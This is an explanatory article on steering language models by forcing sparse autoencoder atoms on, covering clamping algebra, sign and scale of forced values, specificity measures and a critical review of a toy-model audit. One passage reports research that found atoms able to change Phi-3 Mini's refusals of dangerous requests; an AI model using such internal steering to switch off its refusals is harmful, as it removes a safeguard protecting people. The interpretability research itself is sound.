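# Steering with sparse autoencoder atoms: forcing a dictionary direction on and measuring the change in a target feature

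## Sparse autoencoders, atoms and the question a steering test answers

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few fixed directions, called atoms, from a learned dictionary that may hold thousands or millions of them. Many atoms seem to correspond to something a person can name, such as mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge or discussions of neuroscience. A steering test checks this correspondence by setting an atom to a chosen value regardless of the input, letting the larger network finish its computation, and measuring how much the named property increases in the output and what else changes.

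### Activations, directions and superposition

A neural network computes in layers, each turning one list of numbers into another. These intermediate lists are the network's activations. A list of d numbers is a vector, or a point in d-dimensional space. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep one vector for each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this running vector as the residual stream. It begins as the token's embedding, a vector that represents the token. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear projection and writes to it by adding its output, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. An experimenter can therefore add a vector partway through the network just as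 a layer does, and the later layers receive only the sum.

Rotating the residual stream, and rotating the matrices that read from and write to it to match, leaves the model's behavior exactly the same. We therefore have no reason to expect any single coordinate to be meaningful, and if the stream has interpretable parts, they lie along directions that need not match the coordinate axes.

That idea is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that each feature has a direction in activation space, and that the activation is the sum of the directions of all the features present, each multiplied by the feature's strength. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the one for "queen". The feature itself can be a complicated function of the text, since only the step from features to activations has to be linear.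 Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, found "feature" hard to define. They considered arbitrary functions of the input and properties that humans understand, but leaned towards properties to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. For a steering test, a feature can simply be a property of the input or output that someone can check for. The hypothesis has exceptions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) cites recent work in which interpretable features have a more complicated geometry than a single direction, and one atom can match those features only partly.

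A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, but for exponentially many that are almost perpendicular. Superposition means using these almost perpendicular directions to store more features than there are dimensions. Features stored this way interfere with each other. If two directions have a cosine of 0.1, a feature present at strength 5 along one of them also registers as 0.5 along the other. There is little interference when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because they are then seldom present together.

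Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny model to store five features in two dimensions and varied the sparsity. When the features were always present, the model stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored four features as two antipodal pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions along one line. At 90% it stored all five in a pentagon. They say it is "very unclear" what carries over to real networks. But if real networks store features even roughly this way, pushing along one feature's direction also changes any features whose directions overlap with it, and pushing the wrong way along an antipodal pair turns on the opposite feature.

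### The autoencoder and its atoms

An SAE tries to undo this packing. In the notation of Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, it consists of two steps:

z = σ(xW_enc + b_enc)  (encoder)

x̂ = zW_dec + b_dec  (decoder)

Here x is the activation and z is the code, a much longer list with one number for each atom. The function σ is a selection rule that sets most of those numbers to zero. Row j of the matrix W_dec is d_j, the decoder direction of atom j, and z_j is that atom's code value on this input. The decoder computes x̂ = b_dec + Σ z_j d_j, a constant plus a weighted sum of the directions of the few atoms with nonzero code values. Training adjusts both matrices and both constants to make x̂ close to x while keeping the number of nonzero code values small. The reconstruction error is x − x̂.

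The reconstruction error can be large. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million atoms on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 atoms fired on a token, and the reconstructions left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained. About 65% of the atoms in the largest SAE were dead, meaning that they never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, replaced activations inside OpenAI's GPT-4 with the reconstructions of a 16-million-atom SAE. The model then predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power.

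Jørgensen and Hansen call the encoder matrix "detective" and the decoder matrix generative. Since feature directions overlap, a good detector for one feature has to subtract what its neighbours contribute, so its weights may not look much like the feature's own direction. The decoder direction is the vector that enters the reconstruction, so researchers usually treat it, rather than the encoder's weights, as the atom's direction.

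Papers use different names for the entries in an SAE's dictionary. Templeton and colleagues call them "features", so "the Golden Gate Bridge feature" may mean either references to the bridge in a text or entry 31,164,353 of their largest dictionary. Gao and colleagues call them "latents", and Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, use "atoms", the older word from dictionary learning. A dictionary entry and the property it supposedly stands for need separate names, because a steering test checks whether the two correspond. Below, "atom" always means the entry, whatever the source calls it, and "feature" always means the property.

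### Selection rules, and why code values are not negative

Before the selection rule acts, each atom has a pre-activation u, its entry in xW_enc + b_enc, which can be positive or negative. Three selection rules are common, and the last column of the table shows the result of each for five atoms with pre-activations 3.0, 1.2, 0.9, 0.2 and −2.5.

| Rule | What it keeps | Resulting code values |
|---|---|---|
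| ReLU | every positive entry | 3.0, 1.2, 0.9, 0.2, 0 |
| TopK (k = 2) | the k largest entries, if positive | 3.0, 1.2, 0, 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU (threshold 0.5) | entries at or above the threshold | 3.0, 1.2, 0.9, 0, 0 |

ReLU is the oldest of these in SAEs and needs a penalty on the sum of the code values, which also shrinks all of them towards zero. Gao and colleagues introduced TopK to language-model SAEs to remove the penalty, since TopK itself fixes how many atoms may fire. Whether an atom fires then depends on the other atoms too. The third atom in the example has a pre-activation of 0.9 but is set to zero because two others have higher ones. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, proposed JumpReLU because pre-activations are often slightly positive even when the feature is absent, and ReLU lets these false positives through. Lowering the encoder's constant would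 remove them but would also understate every genuine activation. JumpReLU instead gives each atom its own threshold, which sets smaller values to zero and leaves larger ones unchanged.

None of the three rules ever gives a negative code value. TopK needs a ReLU after the selection to guarantee this. Gao and colleagues include one in their code, though it made no visible difference to training because the k largest entries are almost always positive. Zhu and colleagues explain why all three rules behave this way. They derive each rule as one step of a standard sparse coding algorithm, with a penalty that includes the constraint z ≥ 0. An input that points strongly against an atom, like the −2.5 above, gets a code value of zero, the same as an unrelated input. A concept with two poles, such as male and female, therefore needs two atoms, because a single atom can represent only one of the poles.

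Their remedy, AbsTopK, keeps the k entries of largest absolute value with their signs, which in the example would be 3.0 and −2.5. One atom in such an SAE took positive values on "man" and negative ones on "woman". Zhu and colleagues report better reconstruction than TopK and JumpReLU on four language models. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports worse reconstruction than TopK on a small language model, Pythia-160M, and on the vision model DINOv2, and suggests differences in training as a possible cause. It is therefore not settled whether signed codes make reconstruction worse. Most of the SAEs that people steer with have non-negative codes, but this constraint applies only to the encoder, so an experimenter can still overwrite a code value with a negative number.

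### Matching an atom to a feature

A steering test starts with choosing an atom. If the feature's direction is available, the usual choice is the atom with the highest cosine similarity to it (the dot product of the two directions divided by the product of their lengths). In a small artificial model, the experimenter can read the true direction off the weights. In a real model, the direction has to come from a probe, such as the mean activation on texts with the feature minus the mean on texts without it. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, counts a cosine of 0.90 or more as a match in a small model, but lowers the threshold to 0.5 for the language model GPT-2 small because the probed direction only approximates the true one. The comparison normally ignores the cosine's sign, because a direction and its opposite lie on the same line. Experimenters who plan to intervene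 later have to record the sign separately.

An alternative is to compare when the atom fires with when the feature is present. Jørgensen and Hansen did this with posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users tag their own posts. For each atom, they counted a post as a hit if the share of its tokens on which the atom fired passed a threshold, then compared the hits with a tag such as "baseball". They scored the match with a version of F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of hits that carry the tag) and recall (the share of tagged posts that are hits), calibrated so that rare and common tags are comparable. If an atom's hits include 90 of 100 baseball posts and 90 other posts, its recall is 0.9, its precision is 0.5 and its ordinary F1 is about 0.64. A large gap between precision and recall often means that the atom stands for a broader or narrower category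 than the tag. Gao and colleagues used a closely related method, fitting a one-variable classifier to each atom for 61 yes-or-no tasks and keeping the best atom for each task.

Often there is no list of features to start from, so a language model reads the texts on which an atom fires and writes a description, which becomes the atom's label. Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well such texts fitted a proposed description, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (the atom cleanly identifies the text). These ratings cover only the places where the atom fires, so they don't measure how often it fails to fire when the feature is present. Descriptions can also be too broad. Gao and colleagues cite a unit that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An automated scoring method that relied on recall gave the explanation "stop" a high score for this unit.

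### From correlation to intervention

All of these methods are correlational. Cosine similarity compares two fixed vectors without passing any input through the SAE. F1 scores and written descriptions depend on how the encoder responds to texts, and they would be the same if every later layer of the network were deleted. The decoder sets an atom's direction, while the encoder determines when it fires. Bal found atoms that matched their feature's direction with a cosine above 0.999 but never fired for that feature. Even when an atom matches a feature in both direction and firing, its effect on the output depends on what the later layers do with the direction. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) concludes more generally that a causal claim needs an intervention and a measurement of the resulting change.

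*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives an example of an atom whose label describes the text that activates it but not its effect when turned up. The atom fires strongly on tokens like "primary" and has a high input score of 0.82, which measures how well an atom's firing fits its apparent meaning. Turning it up did not make the model write about anything primary. At high strength, the model repeated the word "school", as if completing "primary school", so any effect the atom had was on the next word.

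Correlational matches still have some value. Jørgensen and Hansen's selection included one filter based on an atom's effect on the output. When they removed it and selected atoms by firing alone, steering performance dropped only modestly, which they call surprising. But an average over many atoms doesn't identify the ones that fail, so anyone who wants to rely on a particular atom has to test it.

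The first of two basic interventions, ablation, starts from an input that contains the feature. The experimenter sets the matched atom's code value to zero, decodes, passes the result on and measures what is lost. This amounts to subtracting z_j d_j from the activation, so it changes nothing if the atom was not firing. Ablation tests whether the network's output on that input depends on the atom's contribution. Gao and colleagues ablated atoms one at a time in GPT-2 small and compared the model's scores for every possible token before and after. By their measure of spread, the effect of removing an atom was concentrated on the equivalent of 10–14% of those scores, compared with 60% for removing a single coordinate of the residual stream.

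Unlike ablation, forcing an atom on starts with inputs that lack the feature. The experimenter replaces the atom's code value, normally zero, with a forced value and measures the rise in the feature. Bal divides that rise by the mean absolute change in all the other features to get the steering specificity. A ratio near 1 means that the target changed about as much as the other features did on average. Forcing on tests whether the atom's direction is enough to produce the feature, and neither intervention can replace the other. A network may have a second route to the same output, in which case ablating the atom has little effect even though forcing it on produces the feature. Conversely, a successful forcing test shows how the later layers respond to the direction, but not that the network uses the atom when it processes ordinary text. Forcing an atom on also requires the experimenter to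 choose the size and sign of the new value, which in an ablation is always zero.

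## How an atom is forced on, and what sign and size do in the algebra

A forcing test uses inputs that lack the target feature, so the feature has room to rise. The test also gives new evidence about the atom, because the atom's label normally comes from inputs on which it fires. Templeton and colleagues make this point about their own experiments, in which they interpreted atoms from the texts that activate them, then forced them on in texts that do not.

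### Clamping

Jørgensen and Hansen write out the procedure, which they take from Templeton and colleagues. For an atom f with code value z_f and a forced value c, the steps are:

1. Encode the activation x to get the code z.
2. Decode z and keep the reconstruction error, e = x − x̂(z).
3. Overwrite z_f with c and leave every other code value alone. Call the new code z′.
4. Decode z′ and add the error back, which gives x′ = x̂(z′) + e.
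5. Pass x′ to the later layers and compare the output with that of an untouched run on the same input.

Jørgensen and Hansen do this at every token, including the marker at the start of the text.

Substituting the error into step 4 gives x′ = x + x̂(z′) − x̂(z). The two reconstructions share the decoder's constant and the terms of all the other atoms, so these cancel and only atom f's term is left:

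x′ = x + (c − z_f) d_f

Clamping with the error restored therefore moves the activation only along the atom's decoder direction, because the terms for the rest of the dictionary cancel. A poor reconstruction does not harm the edit, provided that z_f and d_f are good.

The length of the move depends on the atom's existing code value. Suppose z_f is 12 and d_f has length 1. A forced value of 40 adds 28 units of the direction, and a forced value of 10 subtracts 2. Setting c to 0 subtracts the full 12, which is ablation. On an input where the atom is inactive, a forced value of 10 would instead add 10. If the atom fires on only some tokens in a text, the same forced value can therefore add the direction at one token and subtract it at the next.

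Raw forced values are not comparable between SAEs. If d_f had length 0.5, the push of 28 units would move the activation by only 14. Templeton and colleagues avoid this by multiplying the code value by the direction's length, and they state forced values as multiples of the largest code value the atom reaches naturally, such as 10 times the maximum for the Golden Gate Bridge atom. Jørgensen and Hansen tried values from 100 to 575 in Google's Gemma 2. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, settled on 10 and 12 in Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini, though a value of 12 may be a strong push in one model and negligible in another.

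### Minimum clamping and adding

Two common variants differ from clamping only on inputs where the atom already fires. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering language models, introduces minimum clamping, which overwrites the code value only if it is below the forced value:

x′ = x + (max(c, z_f) − z_f) d_f

This can never turn an atom down. Adding is simpler still. It moves the activation by a fixed multiple a of the decoder direction, whatever the atom was doing:

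x′ = x + a d_f

Adding doesn't use the encoder. It keeps the differences between tokens, which clamping removes. If an atom is at 12 on one token and 0 on another, adding 40 effectively puts it at 52 and 40, while clamping it to 40 makes it 40 on both. The main results in *AxBench* come from adding.

The word "clamp" can refer to different operations. In *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025), it means overwriting the code value only where it is already above zero. That suits removing knowledge from a model, but it cannot force on a silent atom. Multiplying the code value by a factor has the same limitation, since any multiple of zero is zero. The table shows how many units of d_f each operation adds when the chosen value is 10.

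| Operation | Atom silent (z_f = 0) | Atom firing (z_f = 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Clamping | +10 | −2 |
| Minimum clamping | +10 | 0 |
| Adding | +10 | +10 |
| Clamping only where the atom fires | 0 | −2 |

For a silent atom, the first three operations are identical. This may be why minimum clamping made no significant difference to the scores in *AxBench*.

This equivalence can fail if an implementation takes z_f before applying the selection rule. The clamping formula in *AxBench* is written this way, perhaps only as shorthand. An atom with a pre-activation of −30 has a code value of zero, so forcing it to 10 should add 10 units. Code that followed the formula literally would add 40, because it would subtract −30 from 10.

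### Leaving out the reconstruction error

Some experimenters pass on the decoded code without adding the error back. The activation then becomes

x′ = x + (c − z_f) d_f − e

and the experiment makes two changes at once. The second has nothing to do with the atom and occurs even when c equals z_f. It can also be the larger of the two. If an SAE leaves 35% of the variance unexplained, as the worst of Templeton and colleagues' reconstructions did, the error is typically about √0.35, or 59%, as long as the activation measured from its mean. For an activation 100 units from the mean, a deliberate push of 28 would come with an unintended one of about 59.

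The remedy is to leave the error out of the comparison run too. Bal does this in a small artificial model, where both the steered and the unsteered outputs come from decoded codes. The error then cancels in the difference between the two activations. It may not cancel in the outputs, because the later layers are nonlinear and may respond differently to the same change from a different starting activation.

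*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes an experiment that moved activations step by step towards a target and recorded the step at which the model's response rose most steeply. That step averaged 41.1 when the target was another genuine activation, 41.5 when it was an SAE's reconstruction of one, and 52.5 when it was random. GPT-2 responded to reconstructions almost as it did to genuine activations, with a small but systematic lag. Restoring the reconstruction error takes only one subtraction and one addition, so there is little reason to accept even a small lag.

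### Target rise, off-target change and their ratio

To score the result, the experimenter needs a number y_i for the presence of each feature i in the output. In Bal's small model, each feature has its own output. In GPT-2 small, Bal uses the average score that the model gives to tokens typical of the concept. With y_i′ for the steered run, the steering specificity and its two parts are:

- target rise = the average over inputs of y_i′ − y_i
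- off-target change = the average of |y_k′ − y_k| over inputs and over all other features k
- steering specificity = target rise / off-target change

The change in the target feature keeps its sign, so a push that suppresses the feature gives a negative ratio. The off-target change uses absolute values because otherwise a rise in one feature could cancel a fall in another.

A high specificity rules out widespread side effects, but because the off-target changes are averaged, it can hide a single large one. Bal's model has 32 features. If forcing an atom raised the target and one other feature by 0.9 each and left the other 30 unchanged, the specificity would be 31, even though the atom would drive both features equally. The largest off-target change is therefore worth reporting too.

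An infinite ratio means that the target moved and no other feature on the list did. Bal treats it as a legitimate result. A median can stay finite when some of the ratios are infinite, but a mean cannot. Where the output has a threshold, the ratio may be infinite only because the push was too small to carry any other listed feature over that threshold.

A ratio of zero is harder to interpret. The atom may be write-inert (forcing it does not move the feature), or the forced value may have been too small or had the wrong sign. If nothing moved at all, the ratio is 0/0, which is undefined, but software may still print it as zero. In an ablation, the atom may also not have been firing to begin with, so Bal reports the fired fraction (the share of inputs containing the feature on which the atom fires) alongside every ratio. Results from a forcing test likewise need to include the forced value,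 as well as the target rise and off-target change used to compute the ratio.

### Controls

The basic control is a run with no intervention. It shows how often the feature appears anyway, which matters when the model samples its output text at random.

To test whether any push of the same size would have the same effect, the experimenter replaces (c − z_f)d_f with a random vector of equal length and repeats the measurement for many such vectors. This is a weak control, since in 4,096 dimensions a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with any given direction and so barely changes the target feature. The GPT-2 experiment also suggests that random changes must be larger than changes towards real activations before models respond. A matched atom might therefore disturb the output more than a random vector does, even if it has no special relation to the feature.

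Other atoms are a more demanding comparison because the network's activations vary along their directions. O'Brien and colleagues made a similar comparison when they looked for atoms that make Phi-3 Mini refuse dangerous requests. They collected the atoms that fired while the model refused to write a manual for making a Molotov cocktail, fewer than 100 of which fired on at least two tokens. They tested candidates with a forced value of 12 on a random sample of 250 prompts. Five atoms reliably changed the model's refusals, while others that had fired during the same refusal did not. So neither the size of the push nor having fired during a refusal was enough to produce the effect. Testing other atoms also gives a rough idea of how common success is. If half of all atoms raised a feature, success with the matched atom would be weak evidence for the match.

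### An antipodal pair, worked through

This example uses invented numbers. A network has a two-dimensional activation h and three features with directions A = (1, 0), B = (−1, 0) and C = (0.2, 0.98). A and B are antipodal. C is almost perpendicular to their line but has a cosine of 0.2 with A. The output for a feature with direction w is ReLU(w·h − 0.1), so a feature registers only when the activation's component along w exceeds 0.1. The SAE has one atom for the line through A and B, with d = (1, 0). The atom's match sign is plus for A and minus for B.

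The example starts from h = 0, where all three outputs are zero. Clamping the atom to c makes the activation (c, 0), and the components along A, B and C become c, −c and 0.2c.

| Forced value | Rise in A | Rise in B | Rise in C | Specificity for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | infinite |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 18 |
| 3 | 2.9 | 0 | 0.5 | 11.6 |

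At +1, A rises by 0.9, and the other two features change by 0 and 0.1, an average of 0.05. The ratio of A's change to that average is 0.9/0.05 = 18. A control push of the same length along (0, 1) leaves A at zero and raises C by 0.88, so the rise in A depends on the direction of the push as well as its length.

Changing only the size of the forced value, c, moves the specificity for A from undefined to infinite and then down to 11.6. At 0.05, the push doesn't reach A's threshold, so the specificity is undefined. Between 0.1 and 0.5, the push crosses A's threshold but not C's, so the specificity is infinite. Beyond 0.5, C responds too, and the specificity is 2(c − 0.1)/(0.2c − 0.1), which falls towards 10 as c grows. This limit depends only on the directions, because the components along B and C that can register are 0 and 0.2 of the push, which average 0.1, and everything above 10 comes from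 the thresholds. Two atoms' specificities are therefore comparable only if the experimenter chose their forced values in the same way.

Now suppose the experimenter tests the atom on B by forcing it to +1, the usual meaning of "on". B's rise is 0, the average change in A and C is 0.5, and the specificity for B is exactly zero. Forcing the atom to −1 raises only B, by 0.9, so it would be wrong to conclude from the +1 test that the atom has no effect on B. Before the output's ReLU, forcing +1 lowers B's value from −0.1 to −1.1, which would have shown that the atom and the feature were negatively related, but the ReLU turns both values into 0. The first version of Bal's code had this problem. It pushed every atom towards +1 and measured an effect of exactly 0.0 on a test case whose true match had a weight of −0.82. The corrected version requires the match sign s and forces the atom to s times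 a positive strength.

The encoder could not have produced the −1 that drives B, because its code values are never negative. If the atom's encoder weights equal its direction, with no constant, an input containing A, with h = (1, 0), gives a code value of 1. An input containing B, with h = (−1, 0), gives a pre-activation of −1 and so a code value of zero. The atom is read-inert for B, meaning it never fires when B is present, but it is not write-inert, because forcing it to a negative value produces B. Monitoring the atom would miss every occurrence of B, and ablating it would have no effect on B. Bal found such antipodal pairs in trained SAEs, with steering specificities above 140 for the features that never made the atoms fire.

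Experimenters have forced atoms to negative values in large models. Templeton and colleagues forced an atom for errors in code to −5 times its maximum on a program with a bug, and Claude 3 Sonnet predicted the output that the program would have given without the bug. An ablation would only have set the atom to zero. We cannot tell from the output alone whether the negative value activated an opposite feature, such as "this code is correct", or just cancelled whatever other signs of the error remained.

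### Size in a transformer

In the small example, A's output grows without limit as the forced value increases. A transformer behaves differently because its later layers normalise the activation before using it. According to *Angular Steering* (2025), Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 all apply RMSNorm before each attention block and each MLP block, the two kinds of computation in a transformer layer. RMSNorm divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates, so each block receives a vector of fixed length, apart from learned scaling factors. The block therefore responds to the activation's direction and hardly at all to its original length.

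In a second example, again with invented numbers, an activation has norm 100 and is orthogonal to d. Clamping the silent atom to c gives a new activation with norm √(100² + c²) and cosine c/√(100² + c²) with d. The original content still has length 100, but after normalisation it is 100/√(100² + c²) of the size it would have been without the clamp.

| Forced value | Cosine with d | Original content after normalisation |
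|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.45 | 89% |
| 100 | 0.71 | 71% |
| 300 | 0.95 | 32% |
| 600 | 0.99 | 16% |

Raising the forced value from 300 to 600 barely increases the atom's share but halves what is left of the original content. This loss can cause side effects even in features that don't overlap with the atom, unlike in the small example, where C changed because its direction overlapped with the atom's. At a forced value of 300, a feature with no overlap shrinks to 32% of its strength and may fall below the level at which later layers respond to it. A target feature can also fade at high values if its expression depends on the rest of the text, for instance on grammar.

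The table also shows how extreme a multiple of the maximum can be. If the atom's largest natural code value were 30, this atom alone would never produce a cosine above about 0.29 in such an activation. Ten times the maximum would raise the cosine to 0.95, so the test would measure how the later layers respond to an activation unlike any they normally receive.

The effect of a fixed forced value also depends on the activation's norm. For an activation orthogonal to the direction, a push of 100 gives the steered activation a cosine of 0.89 with the direction if the original norm is 50, and 0.45 if it is 200. Norms tend to grow from layer to layer, so a value tuned at one layer does not carry over to the next. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) therefore sets the added vector's length to a fraction of the current activation's norm and tries fractions from 0 to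 1. A fraction of 1 gives a cosine of 0.71 for an orthogonal activation.

In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) trained linear classifiers to detect truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity in the activations of seven language models. Classifiers trained on only the normalised activations did about as well as those trained on the raw activations, while those trained on only the norms stayed near chance. This suggests that an activation's direction carries the information, which supports using the cosine between the activation and the steering direction as the measure of dose.

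The norm still affected how well the steered models worked. At a cosine of 0.7, making the steered activation 1.2 times as long as the original cut perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text) by a factor of about 1.8 compared with keeping the original length, while the intended effect hardly changed. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer vector leaves more room for the rest of the content. This is hard to reconcile with normalisation, which removes the extra length before any block processes the vector. Another possible explanation is that the residual stream itself keeps the extra length, so the outputs of later blocks change the activation's direction less. However, when they added the same vector at every token, restoring the original norm afterwards made little difference. All their directions were differences between mean activations, not SAE atoms, but the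 geometry of adding a vector is the same for both.

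## Experiments in small models whose true features are known

In a network built from a known list of features, the experimenter can read a feature's direction and presence from the model instead of estimating the direction or judging from a text whether the feature appeared. So a surprising result has to come from the atom or the test itself. Bal's audit, a July 2026 preprint, uses such a network to compare three measurements for each matched atom: how well its direction fits the feature's, whether it fires for the feature, and what happens when it is ablated or forced on.

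### The audit and its two runs

Bal trained a toy model of the kind that Elhage and colleagues introduced. It compresses 32 features into 8 dimensions, then reconstructs them with a single matrix and a ReLU, which gives one output per feature. The model represents 22 of the features well, and Bal's counts refer only to those. Bal then trained TopK SAEs with 128 atoms on the 8-dimensional activations and audited two of them. The good one lets 4 atoms fire at a time. Bal chose the other, which lets 13 fire, because it recovered the features badly.

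Bal matched atoms by absolute cosine and ran the ablation tests on inputs that contained only the target feature. Both the ablation and steering results come from the toy model's own output stage. Ablation specificity, the counterpart of steering specificity, is the fall in the target feature divided by the mean absolute change in the other features.

Bal later reran the experiment with the same settings, but fixed the seeds and used a single processor thread so that others could reproduce the numbers exactly. The table gives the median specificities, with 95% intervals for the rerun.

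| | Good SAE (k = 4) | Degraded SAE (k = 13) |
|---|---|---|
| First run, ablation | 168.8 | 0.0 |
| First run, steering | 149.9 | 21.4 |
| Rerun, ablation | 133.8 (107.0–167.4) | 68.3 (22.0–105.9) |
| Rerun, steering | 37.7 (33.1–41.8) | 16.9 (14.2–21.3) |

In both runs the good SAE beats the degraded one on both tests, and its typical atom is very specific. The sizes of these effects are much less certain. All four medians from the first run fall outside the rerun's intervals, and the good SAE's steering median fell by a factor of four. Part of the difference may come from the choice of pairs, since the rerun's medians cover every feature with a cosine of at least 0.90, including a few outside the 22. But the intervals come from resampling the features of one trained dictionary, so they don't show how much the result would change with another training run, and the rerun has only one seed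 per SAE. Bal acknowledges this and asks readers to treat the figures as showing the shape of an effect.

### Atoms that never fire, and the 77% figure

In the first run, the degraded SAE's median ablation specificity was exactly zero, so Bal checked whether its atoms were firing. Seventeen of its 22 matched atoms had an ablation specificity of 0.0, and none of the 17 fired on any of 500 inputs containing its feature, so there was nothing to ablate. Measuring how often an atom fires on such inputs takes only one pass through the encoder, far less work than an intervention.

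Bal calls an atom with a fired fraction of zero "causally inert". The name is misleading because it describes only the encoder's behavior. Such an atom may still have a large effect when forced on, as the rerun showed.

In the degraded SAE, the atoms in 17 of the 22 matched pairs (77%) were causally inert. Bal's abstract says that up to 77% of the features passing a recovery bar of 0.90 were inert, but the 22 include every matched pair, whatever its cosine. Bal reports a recovery rate of 0.11 for this SAE, which means that only two or three of the 22 passed the bar. The paper identifies one of the 17 inert atoms as having passed, with a cosine of 0.92. Bal's forum post about the first run, *I Ran a Causal Test on Sparse Autoencoders* (mohamed_bal, 2026), describes the result more accurately, as 17 of 22 features that "matched", "including one at 0.92".

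A recovery rate of 0.11 is also about what chance would produce. In 8 dimensions, a random direction has an absolute cosine above 0.90 with a given feature about once in 1,060 tries. With 128 random atoms, the best match exceeds 0.90 about 11% of the time, and its median cosine is about 0.83. The first degraded SAE therefore matched the features no better than 128 random directions would have, which helps explain why most of its "matched" atoms did not fire for them. The 77% figure is little evidence about atoms that researchers would normally accept as matches.

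The rerun gives a usable figure of 17%. Its degraded SAE matched 18 of the 22 features above the bar, and 3 of those 18 atoms never fired. The good SAE matched all 22, and 2 of those atoms (9%) never fired. Bal says that the exact counts changed between runs but the qualitative finding held. The rerun does show again that an atom can pass the bar and never fire. However, it does not confirm the 77%, because a dictionary that recovers 18 features is very different from one that recovers two or three.

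Among atoms that do fire, those with a higher cosine tend to have more specific ablations. The correlation between cosine and the logarithm of ablation specificity was 0.86 in the good SAE and 0.47 in the degraded one. Bal concludes that cosine is least reliable where an audit is most needed. That may be right, but the 0.47 comes from 18 pairs and has a 95% interval from about 0 to 0.77.

### The sign error

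Bal's matching step discarded the sign of the cosine, so the first steering code pushed every matched atom towards +1, the mistake shown in the antipodal example above. One of Bal's software tests exposed this with an atom that pointed against its feature. The measured effect was exactly 0.0, which an atom unrelated to the feature could also have produced.

The corrected code requires a match sign for steering. It also includes a permanent test that steers an opposed atom with each sign. The test passes only if the effect is exactly 0.0 with the wrong sign and positive with the right one.

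It is unclear whether the error affected the first run's steering medians. Bal writes in one place that the tests caught it "immediately", but in another that the original experiment returned zeros for opposed atoms, which hid the pattern that the rerun revealed. If the second account is right, the medians of 149.9 and 21.4 include false zeros.

### Atom 78 and features 1 and 8

With the sign corrected, Bal found that the two silent atoms in the good SAE were among the most effective to force. Atom 78 is the best match for both feature 1 and feature 8, which the toy model stores as an antipodal pair (cosine −0.9998).

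For feature 1, the match sign is plus. The atom fired on every input containing the feature, and ablating it had a specificity of 535. For feature 8, the match sign is minus and the absolute cosine is 0.9997. The atom never fired on inputs containing the feature, so the ablation specificity was zero. When Bal forced the same atom to a negative value, feature 8 rose with a steering specificity of 310.

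Atom 22 behaves the same way. It fires for feature 0, with an ablation specificity of 347, and does not fire for feature 5. Yet forcing it to a negative value raises feature 5 with a specificity of 203. The degraded SAE has three more such atoms, with steering specificities between 143 and 261. Like the atom in the worked example, all five are read-inert but not write-inert for one of their features.

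Only three of the five antipodal pairs that Bal counts here are distinct. The pairs (0, 5) and (1, 8) appear in both SAEs, and (2, 4) appears only in the degraded one. All three come from one toy model, so they show that the pattern can occur but not how often.

The high specificities probably come more from the toy model than from the atoms. An antipodal pair tends to lie along a line nearly orthogonal to the other features, so pushing along that line has little effect on them. The positive sides of the pairs fit this explanation, since their ablation specificities of 535 and 347 are also far above the good SAE's median of 134.

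### Whether the dictionary contains a better match

Bal attributes the silent atoms to the SAE learning one atom for each shared line. This does not explain how the SAE would reconstruct feature 8. Code values cannot be negative, so atom 78 can never contribute to reconstructing that feature. On an input containing only feature 8, either other atoms reconstruct it or the SAE fails to.

The first possibility would change the meaning of the result. Suppose the dictionary also contains an atom that points the same way as feature 8, with a cosine of 0.9990, and fires whenever the feature is present. Bal's matching would still choose atom 78, because 0.9997 is larger in absolute value. The audit would then report feature 8 as invisible to the SAE even though another atom detects it. With 128 atoms for 32 features, the dictionary has more than enough atoms to include one like this.

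Other work on SAEs makes this a serious possibility, since non-negative codes normally lead to separate atoms for opposed concepts. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "pressure too high" and "pressure too low". In Bal's good SAE, features 2 and 4 also seem to have suitable atoms, since only the matches for features 5 and 8 were silent. This counts against Bal's claim that no improvement in the SAE can remove the problem.

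To check this, one could list the atoms that fire when feature 8 appears alone, or repeat the matching with positive cosines only. If a second atom turned up, the unsigned matching would be at fault. Otherwise, the SAE would be failing to represent feature 8, and its reconstruction error on those inputs would show this.

### Structural and competitive inertness

Bal distinguishes two reasons why a matched atom might never fire. One is structural inertness, as with atom 78, which points against feature 8. This can be detected before running any input through the network, because the list of matches contains the same atom twice with opposite signs. A matching procedure that allows each atom only one feature would hide this, so Bal lets several features share an atom and treats each such collision as a finding.

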